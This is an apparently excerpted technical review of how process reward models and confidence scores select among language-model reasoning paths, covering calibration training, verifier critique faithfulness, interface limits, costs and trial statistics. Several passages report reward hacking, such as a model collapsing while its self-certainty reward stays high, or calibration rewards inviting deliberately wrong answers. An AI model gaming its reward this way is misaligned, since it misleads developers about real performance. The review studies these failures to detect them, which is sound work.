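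Overconfidence is harder to filter out because the path looks normal. It doesn't change the ranking if the generator is equally overconfident in every path, but the ranking gets worse when the text of a familiar but wrong method is more predictable than that of the right one. For example, a problem may resemble a textbook exercise except for one unusual condition, and a path that ignores the condition can follow the textbook solution almost word for word.

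The generator may also ignore the condition in every path, in which case majority voting and confidence are both misleading. A PRM might still detect the mistake, unless it tends to overlook the same condition.

### Training a model to be certain

Right answers often have higher confidence, so rewarding confidence directly might improve a generator. Intuitor (Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with self-certainty and needs no answer key. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such training continues longer than in the original work.

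Qwen2.5-3B was trained on MATH problems for about six passes through the data, with self-certainty as the reward. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass and later collapsed, while self-certainty stayed high. The model had learned to add unrelated new questions to its solutions. When the reward was low entropy instead, accuracy fell even sooner, and the model repeated text without solving the problem. A developer without an answer key would have seen only that the reward was high.

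The table compares this with other rewards. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on a different and harder set of problems:

| Reward during training | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.6% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Self-certainty | 1.1% | 12.4% | 46.6% | 69.8% |
| PRM score | 74.6% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 58.0% |
| Self-certainty and PRM score | 82.3% | 63.6% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
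| Right final answers | 84.6% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 72.0% |

Training on self-certainty caused the smaller model to collapse but improved the larger one on MATH-500. When the smaller model was trained on the PRM score alone, its measured accuracy rose and then dropped while the PRM score kept rising. Part of that drop occurred because the model stopped marking its final answer in the way the checking program required.

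The combined method, PRISM, compares each solution with others to the same problem on both self-certainty and PRM score, then adds the results. Self-certainty encourages the model to keep to the required format, while the PRM limits the reward for confident mistakes. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only be as good as its PRM.

Their paper also compares the two scores on the original 3-billion-parameter model's single solutions to the MATH-500 problems. The separation between right and wrong answers was 0.89 for GenPRM and 0.44 for self-certainty. The measure appears to be equivalent to AUROC, in which case 0.44 is slightly worse than chance. The comparison is between solutions to different problems, so it doesn't measure how well either score ranks solutions to the same problem.

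### Training confidence to match accuracy

Another approach is to reward a model for being confident only when it is right, as Guided by Gut does with its penalty for confident mistakes. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, apply the idea to stated confidence, which the model gives as a number from 1 to 10. Their method, C3RL, adds up three rewards:

- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one;
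- a bonus if the answer is right and the rating is above 5, or if the answer is wrong and the rating is 5 or below, with an equal penalty otherwise;
- a bonus for solving a question that the original model always got wrong, and a penalty for failing one that it always got right.

The first and third parts are there to block a shortcut. A model that earns rewards only for calibration can deliberately give a wrong answer with a low rating. Something like this may have happened to Llama-3.2-3B with an earlier method, SaySelf. The table shows averages over three sets of text questions:

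| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B accuracy | Qwen calibration gap | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Llama calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 0.337 | 43.9% | 0.276 |
| Correctness only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 48.9% | 0.380 |
| SaySelf (calibration only) | 56.6% | 0.117 | 23.3% | 0.081 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 50.1% | 0.159 |

Training for correctness alone made both models more accurate but left them badly overconfident. C3RL produced much better calibration while keeping nearly all of Qwen's accuracy gain and slightly increasing Llama's. With Llama, an earlier method called RLCR was better calibrated (0.112) than C3RL but less accurate (46.7%).

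Better calibration makes it easier to decide when to stop sampling. Yang, Yuan and colleagues add up the ratings behind each answer and stop once one answer is far enough ahead. They report better accuracy than majority voting with up to 12 times fewer samples. It is less clear whether the ratings are good at ranking paths for the same question. The bonus is the same for a rating of 6 as for a rating of 10, so training doesn't directly reward the model for distinguishing a good path from an excellent one. For Qwen, C3RL's ratings separated right from wrong answers across questions with an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.744 for agreement among ten samples.

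### How the failures show up

A developer with a set of problems whose answers are known can detect most of these failures by plotting the selector's accuracy and majority voting's accuracy against the number of paths. If the winning path's score keeps rising while the selector's accuracy levels off or falls, the selector is choosing paths that were scored too high. Calibration averaged over all paths can miss this, because only the highest scores determine which path is chosen. In the invented example at the start of this section, every path with a score of 0.95 was wrong. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore proposes checking calibration among the top scores before deployment, using independently verified answers.

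The winning paths also show which kind of failure is at work:

| Failure | With a PRM | With a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or unfinished output | Winners are short and make few claims that could be wrong | Winners repeat themselves or stop at the length limit |
| Sensitivity to form | Scores rise with redundant steps or a new order of steps | Scores rise with stock phrases and predictable text |
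| Overstated chance of success | Adaptive sampling stops after one or two paths, even on hard problems | Confidence stays high on questions that the generator usually gets wrong |
| Misread question | Each step follows from the last, but the path answers a different question | Most or all paths give the same wrong answer with high confidence |
| Training on the score itself | The score rises while answers become empty, elaborate or badly formatted | Confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike |

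A misread question is the hardest of these to notice without known answers, because correct solutions also get high scores and agree closely. Comparing a few selected paths with the original question can reveal the misreading, as can a check by a model from a different family.

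## What each score explains and how it can be steered

A developer who finds that a wrong path has won needs to know why it won and what to change. Step scores, written critiques and token probabilities can all look like explanations, but a score can be interpretable in three senses:

- **Location.** The score points to a suspect step.
- **Reason.** The scorer writes down what is wrong with the step.
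- **Cause.** A user can see how the scorer arrived at its verdict.

A verifier may give a correct reason for rejecting a proof even if something else caused the rejection. Suppose a verifier tends to reject proofs in an unfamiliar notation. It rejects one such proof and reports a sign error that really is there. The verifier would also reject a sound proof in that notation, but the user couldn't tell that from its report.

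| Scorer | Location | Reason | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative PRM | Yes, with mistakes | No | No |
| Generative PRM | Yes, with mistakes | Yes, but sometimes a wrong one | Not reliably |
| Confidence score | Weakly | No | Only which tokens lowered the score |
| Internal-state probe | About as well as a PRM | No | Not by itself |

A discriminative PRM gives each step only a number, so a person still has to work out what is wrong with a low-scoring step. Researchers can investigate the cause only indirectly, by altering the input. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that scores stayed high when the question was removed, and Tiwari and colleagues found the same for the Qwen PRM. This suggests that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is consistent with itself.

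Anyone can see how a confidence score was calculated and list the tokens that lowered the average. But an improbable token may be a mistake, an unusual word or a choice between two good methods, and the formula does not distinguish between them. In tests by Ni and colleagues, even the best confidence score was only slightly better than random at finding wrong steps.

A probe can decode information from the generator's internal signals, but this doesn't show what caused the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish between information that a probe can decode, information that changes the verdict when researchers edit it, and information that the model actually used. They tested 50 open models that compare pairs of answers, on a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but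 a probe trained on their internal signals agreed with them 84.6% of the time. The probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

Editing the signals in the middle layers also changed many verdicts, but Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim that the models used the information the probe decoded. By the same reasoning, a probe that flags a step shows that the generator's signals contain evidence of a mistake, but not what caused the mistake. The probe's advantage also disappeared on two tasks where the models scored one answer at a time, which is closer to what a PRM does.

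*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that a scorer given only text can't distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a justification written afterwards. A PRM also can't check anything that a model works out without writing it down, because it scores only written reasoning.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The written critique is the main attraction of a generative PRM, so it matters how often the critique is right. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested this on 888 university-level proofs written by language models. Experts judged each proof and marked its errors. Eleven general models then acted as verifiers, and another model checked whether their reasons and error locations matched those of the experts. These are five of the results:

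| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Across all eleven verifiers, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 points when a rejection counted only if its reason was also right. About one in five correct rejections therefore had a wrong or incomplete reason, and for GPT-5.5 it was one in four. The proofs were unusually hard to judge because Kong and colleagues had kept those on which a verifier's repeated checks disagreed.

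The reasons models gave were more reliable in a test on hardware code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that 94% of correct bug reports named the real defect. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset. Some weaker reviewers caught bugs mainly because they rejected almost everything.

Training on verdicts alone leaves room for this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a proof verifier to match experts' scores. A verifier trained this way can invent a flaw in a bad proof and still earn the full reward, as long as its score is right. They therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The new reward was

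$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}},$$

so a perfect score supported only by invented flaws now earns nothing. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

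Studies of models that choose the better of two responses show the same problem. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts and found that even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. In one example, o3-mini and o3 both preferred the right set of advertisements. o3-mini praised the emoji and the labelling and matched none of the four human reasons, while o3 checked the length limit and the product name and matched three. This measure gives no credit for valid reasons that the experts left out, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model's reasons were wrong. Training a judge on verdicts alone reduced its agreement with human reasons. Rewarding the reasons as well raised agreement from 25% to 37%.

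A critique can also reach a verdict that contradicts its own step-by-step analysis, which is one of the faults listed in *ScalePRM*'s prompt for checking critiques. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) grades each rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues and whether it supports the verdict. It combines the grades with a geometric mean, so one bad grade lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Grades of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

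Training Qwen3-8B on these grades as well as on verdicts raised its accuracy on two judge benchmarks, from 73.5% to 76.2% and from 48.3% to 52.0%. Better supervision of a judge's reasons can therefore improve its verdicts too.

### Does the critique decide the verdict?

A critique can be correct and still have no influence on the verdict, and it certainly has none when the verdict comes first. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) studied a small verifier that checks coding agents' reports. The verifier's output shows whether its list of errors will be empty before it describes any errors. Stopping the output at that point gave an F1 of 83.43, compared with 83.41 for the full output.

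Generative PRMs usually write a critique before giving a verdict. Ye and colleagues argue that this ties the verdict to the reasoning, because the probability of the verdict token depends on the text before it. But the critique may itself follow from a leaning the model already had towards "correct" or "incorrect".

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found signs of this in Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench. When the model wrongly accepted a step, its critique tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it wrongly rejected one, it often treated a matter of wording as an error. To test whether the leaning came before the critique, they did the following:

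1. Have the verifier check each flawed solution 16 times, and keep the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step.
2. Record the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the critique of the faulty step.
3. Subtract the average state before wrong acceptances from the average state before correct rejections.
4. Add a multiple of this difference to the hidden state at every paragraph break while the verifier checks new solutions.

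On the MATH part of ProcessBench, this reduced wrong acceptances by up to 33.3%. A similar adjustment towards leniency reduced wrong rejections by up to 56.5%. Both figures come from the best of many settings, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The results suggest that the verifier's leaning toward a verdict partly forms before the critique, but they don't show that the critique has no effect. After the adjustment, the verifier sometimes redid a calculation and identified the error, and this recalculation may have changed the verdict. A stronger test would replace the critique while keeping the earlier hidden state fixed.

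Irrelevant information can also affect a critique. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges the same pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels. The judges' rankings and explanations both shifted with the labels. The effect was smaller when the judges had to write notes citing evidence, then score the summaries using only those notes. The study did not involve reasoning steps, but a developer could run the same test on a generative PRM by attaching a false author label to a path.

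### How a survey rated the types of reward

The survey of PRMs by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues compares PRMs with ORMs and rule-based rewards, which use hand-written rules. It rates them on six qualities, including interpretability and resistance to hacking, which means raising the score without improving the work:

| Reward | Interpretability | Resistance to hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Highest | Lowest |
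| ORM | Lowest | Highest |
| PRM | Between the two | Between the two |

The survey's ratings are judgments supported by arguments rather than by a common experiment. It bases its interpretability rating for PRMs mainly on their ability to locate errors, and also on the written justifications that generative PRMs produce. It does not test whether those justifications are correct or whether they determine the verdict.

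The team's one measurement on hacking was of length in PRM800K, where the standard deviation was 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole paths. The team infers that a generator can more easily raise step scores by padding. However, variation in length doesn't show that a PRM rewards length. The survey also counts checking against known answers as a safeguard of ORMs, but those answers are available in training, not when an ORM chooses between paths for a new problem. The survey does not rate confidence scores.

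### When the working has to be valid

Controllability is the power to change what a selector selects for. It matters most when a right answer is not enough. Suppose a teacher wants a worked solution for simplifying 16/64, and a generator writes three paths. The scores are invented:

| Path | Answer | Lowest PRM step score | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cancel the 6 in 16 with the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
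| B. Divide both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C. Divide 16 by 16 and 64 by 8 | 1/8 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

Paths A and B both reach the right answer, 1/4, but only B's reasoning is sound enough to show a class. Majority voting picks 1/4 without distinguishing between the paths. An ORM's training labels would also be the same for both, and in this example A has the higher confidence score. Right answers with flawed reasoning are common in harder mathematics. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, annotators found a faulty step in more than half of the solutions with right answers.

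The teacher can get B from a PRM if its **labels** record whether each step is correct. Labels based on sampled continuations would probably mark the false cancellation as correct, because the model writing them can easily go on to write 1/4. Labels can also record how serious a mistake is. Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. The experts kept labeling after the first error, because minor slips often come before a fatal one.

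The mix of labels affects how strict the verifier is. Most of the proofs Kong and colleagues chose for labelling contained errors, which could have taught their verifier to reject too many proofs. They therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples.

A generative verifier can also follow **written criteria**, so a developer can change the standard without new labels. Shao and colleagues gave their verifier a rubric with a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. But changing the instructions can also make a verifier reject more sound solutions. When Zhou, Zhou and colleagues used a more critical prompt with Qwen3-1.7B, it located the error in 22.2% of flawed GSM8K solutions, up from 17.9%, but its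 acceptance of sound solutions fell from 96.4% to 76.7%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved about as much at locating errors, and its acceptance of sound solutions fell by only 2.1 points.

A developer who can access the verifier's weights can control it more finely by adjusting its hidden states. In another version of the method, a small probe predicts whether a solution is sound, and the software then makes the verifier stricter or more lenient. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3. A majority vote over four separate checks reached 72.2 but used about four times as much computation.

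**Thresholds** set how much doubt a user will tolerate. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if all eight of their verifier's checks accept it. If each check accepts a proof with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of acceptance is

$$P(\text{accept})=q^8.$$

If a proof must pass all of eight independent checks, a valid proof that passes 97% of single checks is accepted 78% of the time, while an invalid one that passes 70% of them is accepted only 6% of the time. The checks tend to make the same mistakes, so the rule helps less than this calculation suggests. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues used a stricter rule that let the search stop early only if a proof passed all 64 checks.

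The aggregation rule is the easiest control to change because changing it requires no training. The minimum rule suits the teacher, since one false step makes a worked solution invalid. However, selecting for valid working can somewhat reduce the accuracy of final answers.

### What a developer can change about confidence

Confidence scores also have controls, but these mostly change how or where the software measures certainty, and none lets the teacher ask for valid working.

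Temperature changes which paths the generator writes. If a generator gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. A higher temperature would therefore produce more alternatives to a mistake the generator often makes, but temperature affects valid and invalid steps alike. If the software calculates confidence from the adjusted probabilities, temperature can also change how the paths rank.

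A developer can also choose which part of a path to measure confidence on. Scoring only the end, as one version of DeepConf does, would hardly separate A from B, because both end with 1/4. Scoring the stretch with the lowest confidence would help only if the generator's confidence was low at the false cancellation.

Retraining the generator gives more control, but its effect depends on the reward. Guided by Gut penalises confidence in wrong answers, and C3RL also bases its rewards on final answers. Both would reward high confidence in path A. To teach the generator to be confident only in valid working, a developer would need labels for the working itself, which are also what they would need to train a PRM.

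Asking the generator to rate its own work is a partial exception, because the prompt can name a criterion. Shao and colleagues found that their generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then used a separate verifier to train the generator to write a proof followed by a critique of it, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate self-assessment. After this training, the generator's ratings were useful for selection, and the proofs it rated highest out of 32 attempts were significantly better than average.

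### Can a verifier disagree with the generator?

The main argument for a separate verifier is that it can rank paths differently from the generator. Suppose a problem requires a formula that the generator gets wrong with a probability of 0.95. About 95 paths in 100 will contain the wrong formula, and its log-probability will be −0.05, compared with −3.00 for the right one. Majority voting and confidence will then both favour the wrong formula. More generally, confidence can't reveal an error that the generator makes with high probability, because the score is a measure of that probability. A PRM that has learned the right formula can give the other five paths a higher score.

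But a PRM is often less independent than it looks. In the tree-search tests by Cinquin and colleagues, for example, the Qwen team had built the PRM from the same model that wrote the paths. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" when a PRM learns from data that a similar model wrote or checked, since the two can share blind spots. If a PRM misses 20% of wrong steps and those are the ones the generator is surest about, it will catch few of the mistakes that confidence misses. The survey suggests using a group of verifiers with different designs and training data, but it reports no experiment showing how much this would help.

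Some evidence supports the concern about shared blind spots. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which verifiers were too lenient towards their own solutions and those of models from the same family. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite Jack Lu and colleagues, who found that verification is particularly effective when the verifier and the solver come from different model families.

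An independent verifier can still miss a mistake. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers, and found that stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. On the hardest problems, a more capable verifier sometimes gave little advantage over a weaker one.

A verifier can still disagree usefully with a generator that shares its origin. Shao and colleagues trained their proof generator starting from the verifier's own weights, yet the separate verifier still caught flaws that the generator had passed. The Qwen PRM that beat majority voting on ScienceQA with paths from Qwen3-8B must also have chosen a right answer over the majority's wrong one on some questions. A developer can measure this by taking problems where most paths agree on a wrong answer but at least one is right, and counting how often the verifier ranks a right path first.

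## Choosing a score for a given job: access, cost and a trial run

A developer choosing between a PRM and a confidence score can check which scores the generator's interface allows, estimate what each would cost, and test the affordable ones on problems with known answers. The first two steps are quick and often leave only one or two candidates to test.

### Which scores the interface allows

| What the developer can get from the generator | Scores this makes possible |
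|---|---|
| Text only | Majority voting, PRM, ORM, stated confidence |
| The probability of each chosen token | Average log-probability, perplexity |
| The 20 most probable tokens at each position | DeepConf's scores, the logit gap, usually P(True) |
| The full distribution at each position | Exact entropy, self-certainty as Kang and colleagues define it |
| Hidden states | Internal-state probes, TrajSelector |

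The strongest commercial models mostly offer only the first row. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists three other models in the family that support them only when hidden reasoning is turned off, so a developer can't use both at once. GPT-6.2, released in November, has its own migration guide, so its limits need to be checked separately.

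According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for use with OpenAI's software ignores requests for log probabilities and returns one path per request, so best-of-16 takes 16 requests. Recent Claude models reject temperatures below 1, which rules out the settings of 0.6 and 0.8 that many published tests used.

Access can also disappear. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud service (*Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why two newer models returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer reported that the feature had worked until that day, and another that it had stopped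 on Gemini 2.5 too. Neither thread covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released in October. The safest check is to send a test request to the exact model that will do the job.

Interfaces that do return probabilities usually limit them to the most likely tokens. Google's *Content generation parameters* gives a maximum of 20 per position, as does *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library. Twenty is enough for DeepConf but not for exact self-certainty, which averages over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the top 20 supply 0.013% of the terms in that average.

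A developer who runs an open model can get the full distribution, though often not by default. Hugging Face's text-generation server normally returns only the leading tokens, according to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. Saving the full distributions is impractical. For 16 paths of 2,000 tokens, they contain 4.8 billion probabilities, or 9.6 GB at two bytes each, so the server should calculate the score as it generates the text and keep only the result.

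A PRM needs only text, but providers of commercial reasoning models often withhold most of the reasoning. OpenAI returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, according to its *Create a model response*. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface omits the reasoning, while its native interface can return a summary. Without the full reasoning, a PRM can score only the summary or the final write-up, and either may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

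The PRM must also suit the subject and the length of the paths. Yu and colleagues rejected one older type of language model as a scorer because it accepts at most 512 items, and long reasoning paths often had more steps than that. The solutions in ProcessBench are far shorter, so a PRM that does well there may be untested on the paths a reasoning model writes. Some of those paths may also exceed the PRM's input limit.

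### What each score costs

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition:

$$\text{operations}\approx 2\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}.$$

A generator with 7 billion parameters needs about 448 trillion operations to write 16 paths of 2,000 tokens each, or 32,000 tokens in all. Scoring these paths with a discriminative PRM of the same size takes about another 448 trillion, which doubles the total.

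Scoring adds much less to the time. The generator writes each path one token at a time, and for every token the processor must fetch all the model's parameters from memory, which is 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. A processor that reads 2 terabytes per second, about the speed of an NVIDIA A100, takes 7 milliseconds per fetch, or 14 seconds for 2,000 tokens. The 16 paths can share each fetch. The PRM already has the whole text, so it can process thousands of tokens at once, and its speed depends mainly on the arithmetic. At 150 trillion operations per second, it finishes in about three seconds, bringing the total time from 14 seconds to 17.

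The table extends this estimate to other ways of scoring. It assumes that each written check by a generative PRM has 1,000 tokens, and that a beam search with 16 candidates per round takes 20 rounds of 100 tokens each:

| Method | Tokens the scorer processes | Arithmetic, relative to writing the paths | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | None | Almost none | Almost none |
| Discriminative PRM, finished paths | 32,000 | 1× | 3 seconds |
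| Generative PRM, one check per path | 48,000 | 1.5× | 10 seconds |
| Generative PRM, ten checks per path | 192,000 | 6× | 18 seconds |
| Discriminative PRM in beam search, calculations saved between rounds | 32,000 | 1× | 3 seconds |
| Discriminative PRM in beam search, rereading every path each round | 336,000 | 10.5× | 31 seconds |

These times are close to the minimum for one processor working on one problem. A busy server handles many problems at once and already uses more of its arithmetic capacity to generate text, so a PRM slows it down by a larger proportion. Beam search also takes longer than the table shows, because the generator must wait for the scores after every round.

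The last two rows show why a developer should check whether the search software saves the PRM's calculations for the text so far. If it does, the PRM processes only the 100 new tokens per candidate in each round. Otherwise, the PRM processes the first step of a path 20 times.

A 7-billion-parameter PRM also needs 14 GB of memory just to load. For best-of-N, a developer with one small processor can generate all the paths, unload the generator and then load the PRM. Beam search needs both models in memory throughout, which is one reason Guided by Gut saved so much memory with a small generator.

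A developer can also pay a commercial model to judge the paths. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, reading the 16 paths for one problem would cost 6 cents and writing a 1,000-token critique of each would cost 16 cents, or about $45 in total for 200 problems, not counting any hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Luna cost a twentieth as much per token.

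If no suitable PRM exists, labeling data to train one can take more resources than everything else. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 paths, each with 2,000 tokens and ten steps, by sampling eight continuations after each step. The continuations get shorter later in the path but still total about 72,000 tokens per path, or 720 million overall. Best-of-16 would generate about as many tokens on 22,500 problems. Human labeling avoids this computation but requires experts' time.

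Since a PRM doubles the arithmetic, using one to choose among 16 paths should be compared with a majority vote over 32. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a vote over 32 paths from Qwen3-8B solved 124 of 260 problems, while none of the seven existing reward models solved more than 122 when choosing among 16. Their own small verifier solved 130, and for paths of 20 steps it needs less than 0.1% of the arithmetic used to generate them. But a developer would first have to train it on paths from the generator, which Yu and colleagues did with eight NVIDIA H100 processors.

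Using a larger generator is another alternative to a better selector. Ghasemabadi and colleagues measured time and memory for models of several sizes, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A majority vote over 64 paths from the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 5.1 minutes per question and 32 GB of memory. A single path from the 14-billion-parameter model took 6.5 minutes and 36 GB. On AIME 2025, the larger model was right more often (48.4% against 36.7%). On AIME 2024, the two were nearly level in the paper's main comparison (65.8% against 66.7%), although the vote averaged only 57.8% over repeated runs. A developer should therefore test a single path from a larger model before adopting a better selector.

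### Running the trial

The trial needs problems from the real task with known answers, preferably newer than the training data of both the generator and the PRM.

1. Set aside a quarter or so of the problems for tuning. Choose the aggregation rule, any voting weights and any filter on these problems only.
2. Sample the paths once, using the generator, prompt and temperature planned for real use. Save the text, the answers and whatever probabilities the interface returns.
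3. Apply every selector to the same saved paths. Send the scorers neither the right answer nor any sign of which paths agree.
4. Calculate the average accuracy of a single path, the accuracy of majority voting, the accuracy of the shortest path and pass@N.
5. Measure how well each score ranks paths within a question.
6. Compare the selectors problem by problem.

The shortest path here means the shortest one with a readable answer. It is a useful baseline because length alone affects many scores. For example, the product rule favours short paths, and perplexity favours long ones on some benchmarks. If a PRM does no better than picking the shortest path, it may add no useful information beyond length.

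To measure within-question ranking, one can calculate the AUROC separately for each problem that has both right and wrong paths, then average the results. This average leaves out problems that the generator always or never gets right, so the number of problems included should be reported with it.

A developer who plans to use the score to decide how many paths to sample must also check its calibration. The same check is needed if the system will answer "I don't know" or pass a problem to a stronger model when the estimated chance of success is low, two uses that Park and colleagues suggest.

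### Telling a real lead from chance

Suppose that after tuning, 200 test problems remain. With 16 paths per problem, majority voting gets 70% right, the PRM gets 73% and pass@16 is 85%. The PRM appears to have closed a fifth of the gap between voting and a perfect selector. The counts behind these percentages are more informative:

| | PRM right | PRM wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting right | 128 | 12 | 140 |
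| Voting wrong | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

Only 30 problems separate the two selectors, and they split 18 to 12 in the PRM's favour. If the selectors were equally good, each of these problems would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p=2\sum_{k=18}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\Big/2^{30}\approx 0.36.$$

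Two equally good selectors would therefore produce such a result in more than a third of trials with 30 problems on which they differ. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. For the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the split would have to be at least 21 to 9, a lead of six percentage points.

The trial does not show that the selectors are equally good either, because the approximate 95% interval for the PRM's lead, −2.4 to +8.4 points, includes both a small loss and a large gain. If the true rates matched those in the trial, a developer would need about 1,300 problems for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Drawing new paths for the same 200 problems would reduce the noise from sampling paths but would not make the problems more representative.

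Using the same problems and paths for every selector already narrows the interval considerably. If the developer had tested voting and the PRM on two different sets of 200 problems, it would extend almost nine points either side of the estimate instead of a little over five.

When a developer tests many selectors, one may beat voting by luck. If ten selectors were all as good as voting and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would reach a p-value below 0.05. The developer should decide before the trial which comparison will settle the choice, and treat any other winner as a candidate for a second trial.

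In the table, voting failed on 60 problems, but 30 of these had no right path at all, so only a better generator or more paths could help. On the other 30, the PRM found a right path 18 times, but it also lost 12 problems that voting had solved. Picking the better selector for every problem would give 158 right answers, or 79%. No real method can do that, but a vote weighted by PRM scores might keep some of the 18 gains while losing fewer than 12 problems, and it can be tested on the saved paths without new model runs. Reading the 18 gains and 12 losses may also reveal a pattern, such as the PRM helping with algebra and doing harm in geometry.

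If a larger trial is not practical, the developer should choose the method that needs less computation. These results would not justify doubling the computation to use the PRM, so the developer should keep majority voting.

### Which score to try first

The table below gives a starting point for common situations, though the trial results may justify a different choice. When two situations apply, the one that limits access takes priority. For example, a developer with open-ended answers and no token probabilities cannot use a confidence score, even if memory is scarce.

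| Situation | Score to try first | Result that would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No token probabilities | PRM suited to the subject, with majority voting as the reference | Voting matches the PRM at equal cost, or the interface hides the steps that the PRM needs |
| No suitable PRM | Rank-weighted voting by confidence | Within-question ranking is close to 0.5. Use plain voting, or train a generative ORM if labelled questions are available |
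| Weak generator | PRM with best-of-N | Accuracy falls as N grows, or one path from a larger generator does better for the same cost |
| Long reasoning paths | Vote weighted by confidence near the end of each path | A verifier trained on this generator's long paths wins, or the weights add nothing to a plain vote |
| Open-ended answers | Generative verifier with written criteria | Experts who do not know how each answer was chosen rate its choices no higher than random ones |
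| Need to locate errors | PRM trained on whether each step is correct | It flags too many sound steps, or a strong general model finds more first errors with similar false alarms |
| Tight memory | Confidence-weighted vote | A small probe fits in memory and wins, or a PRM loaded after the paths are finished wins by enough to justify the delay |
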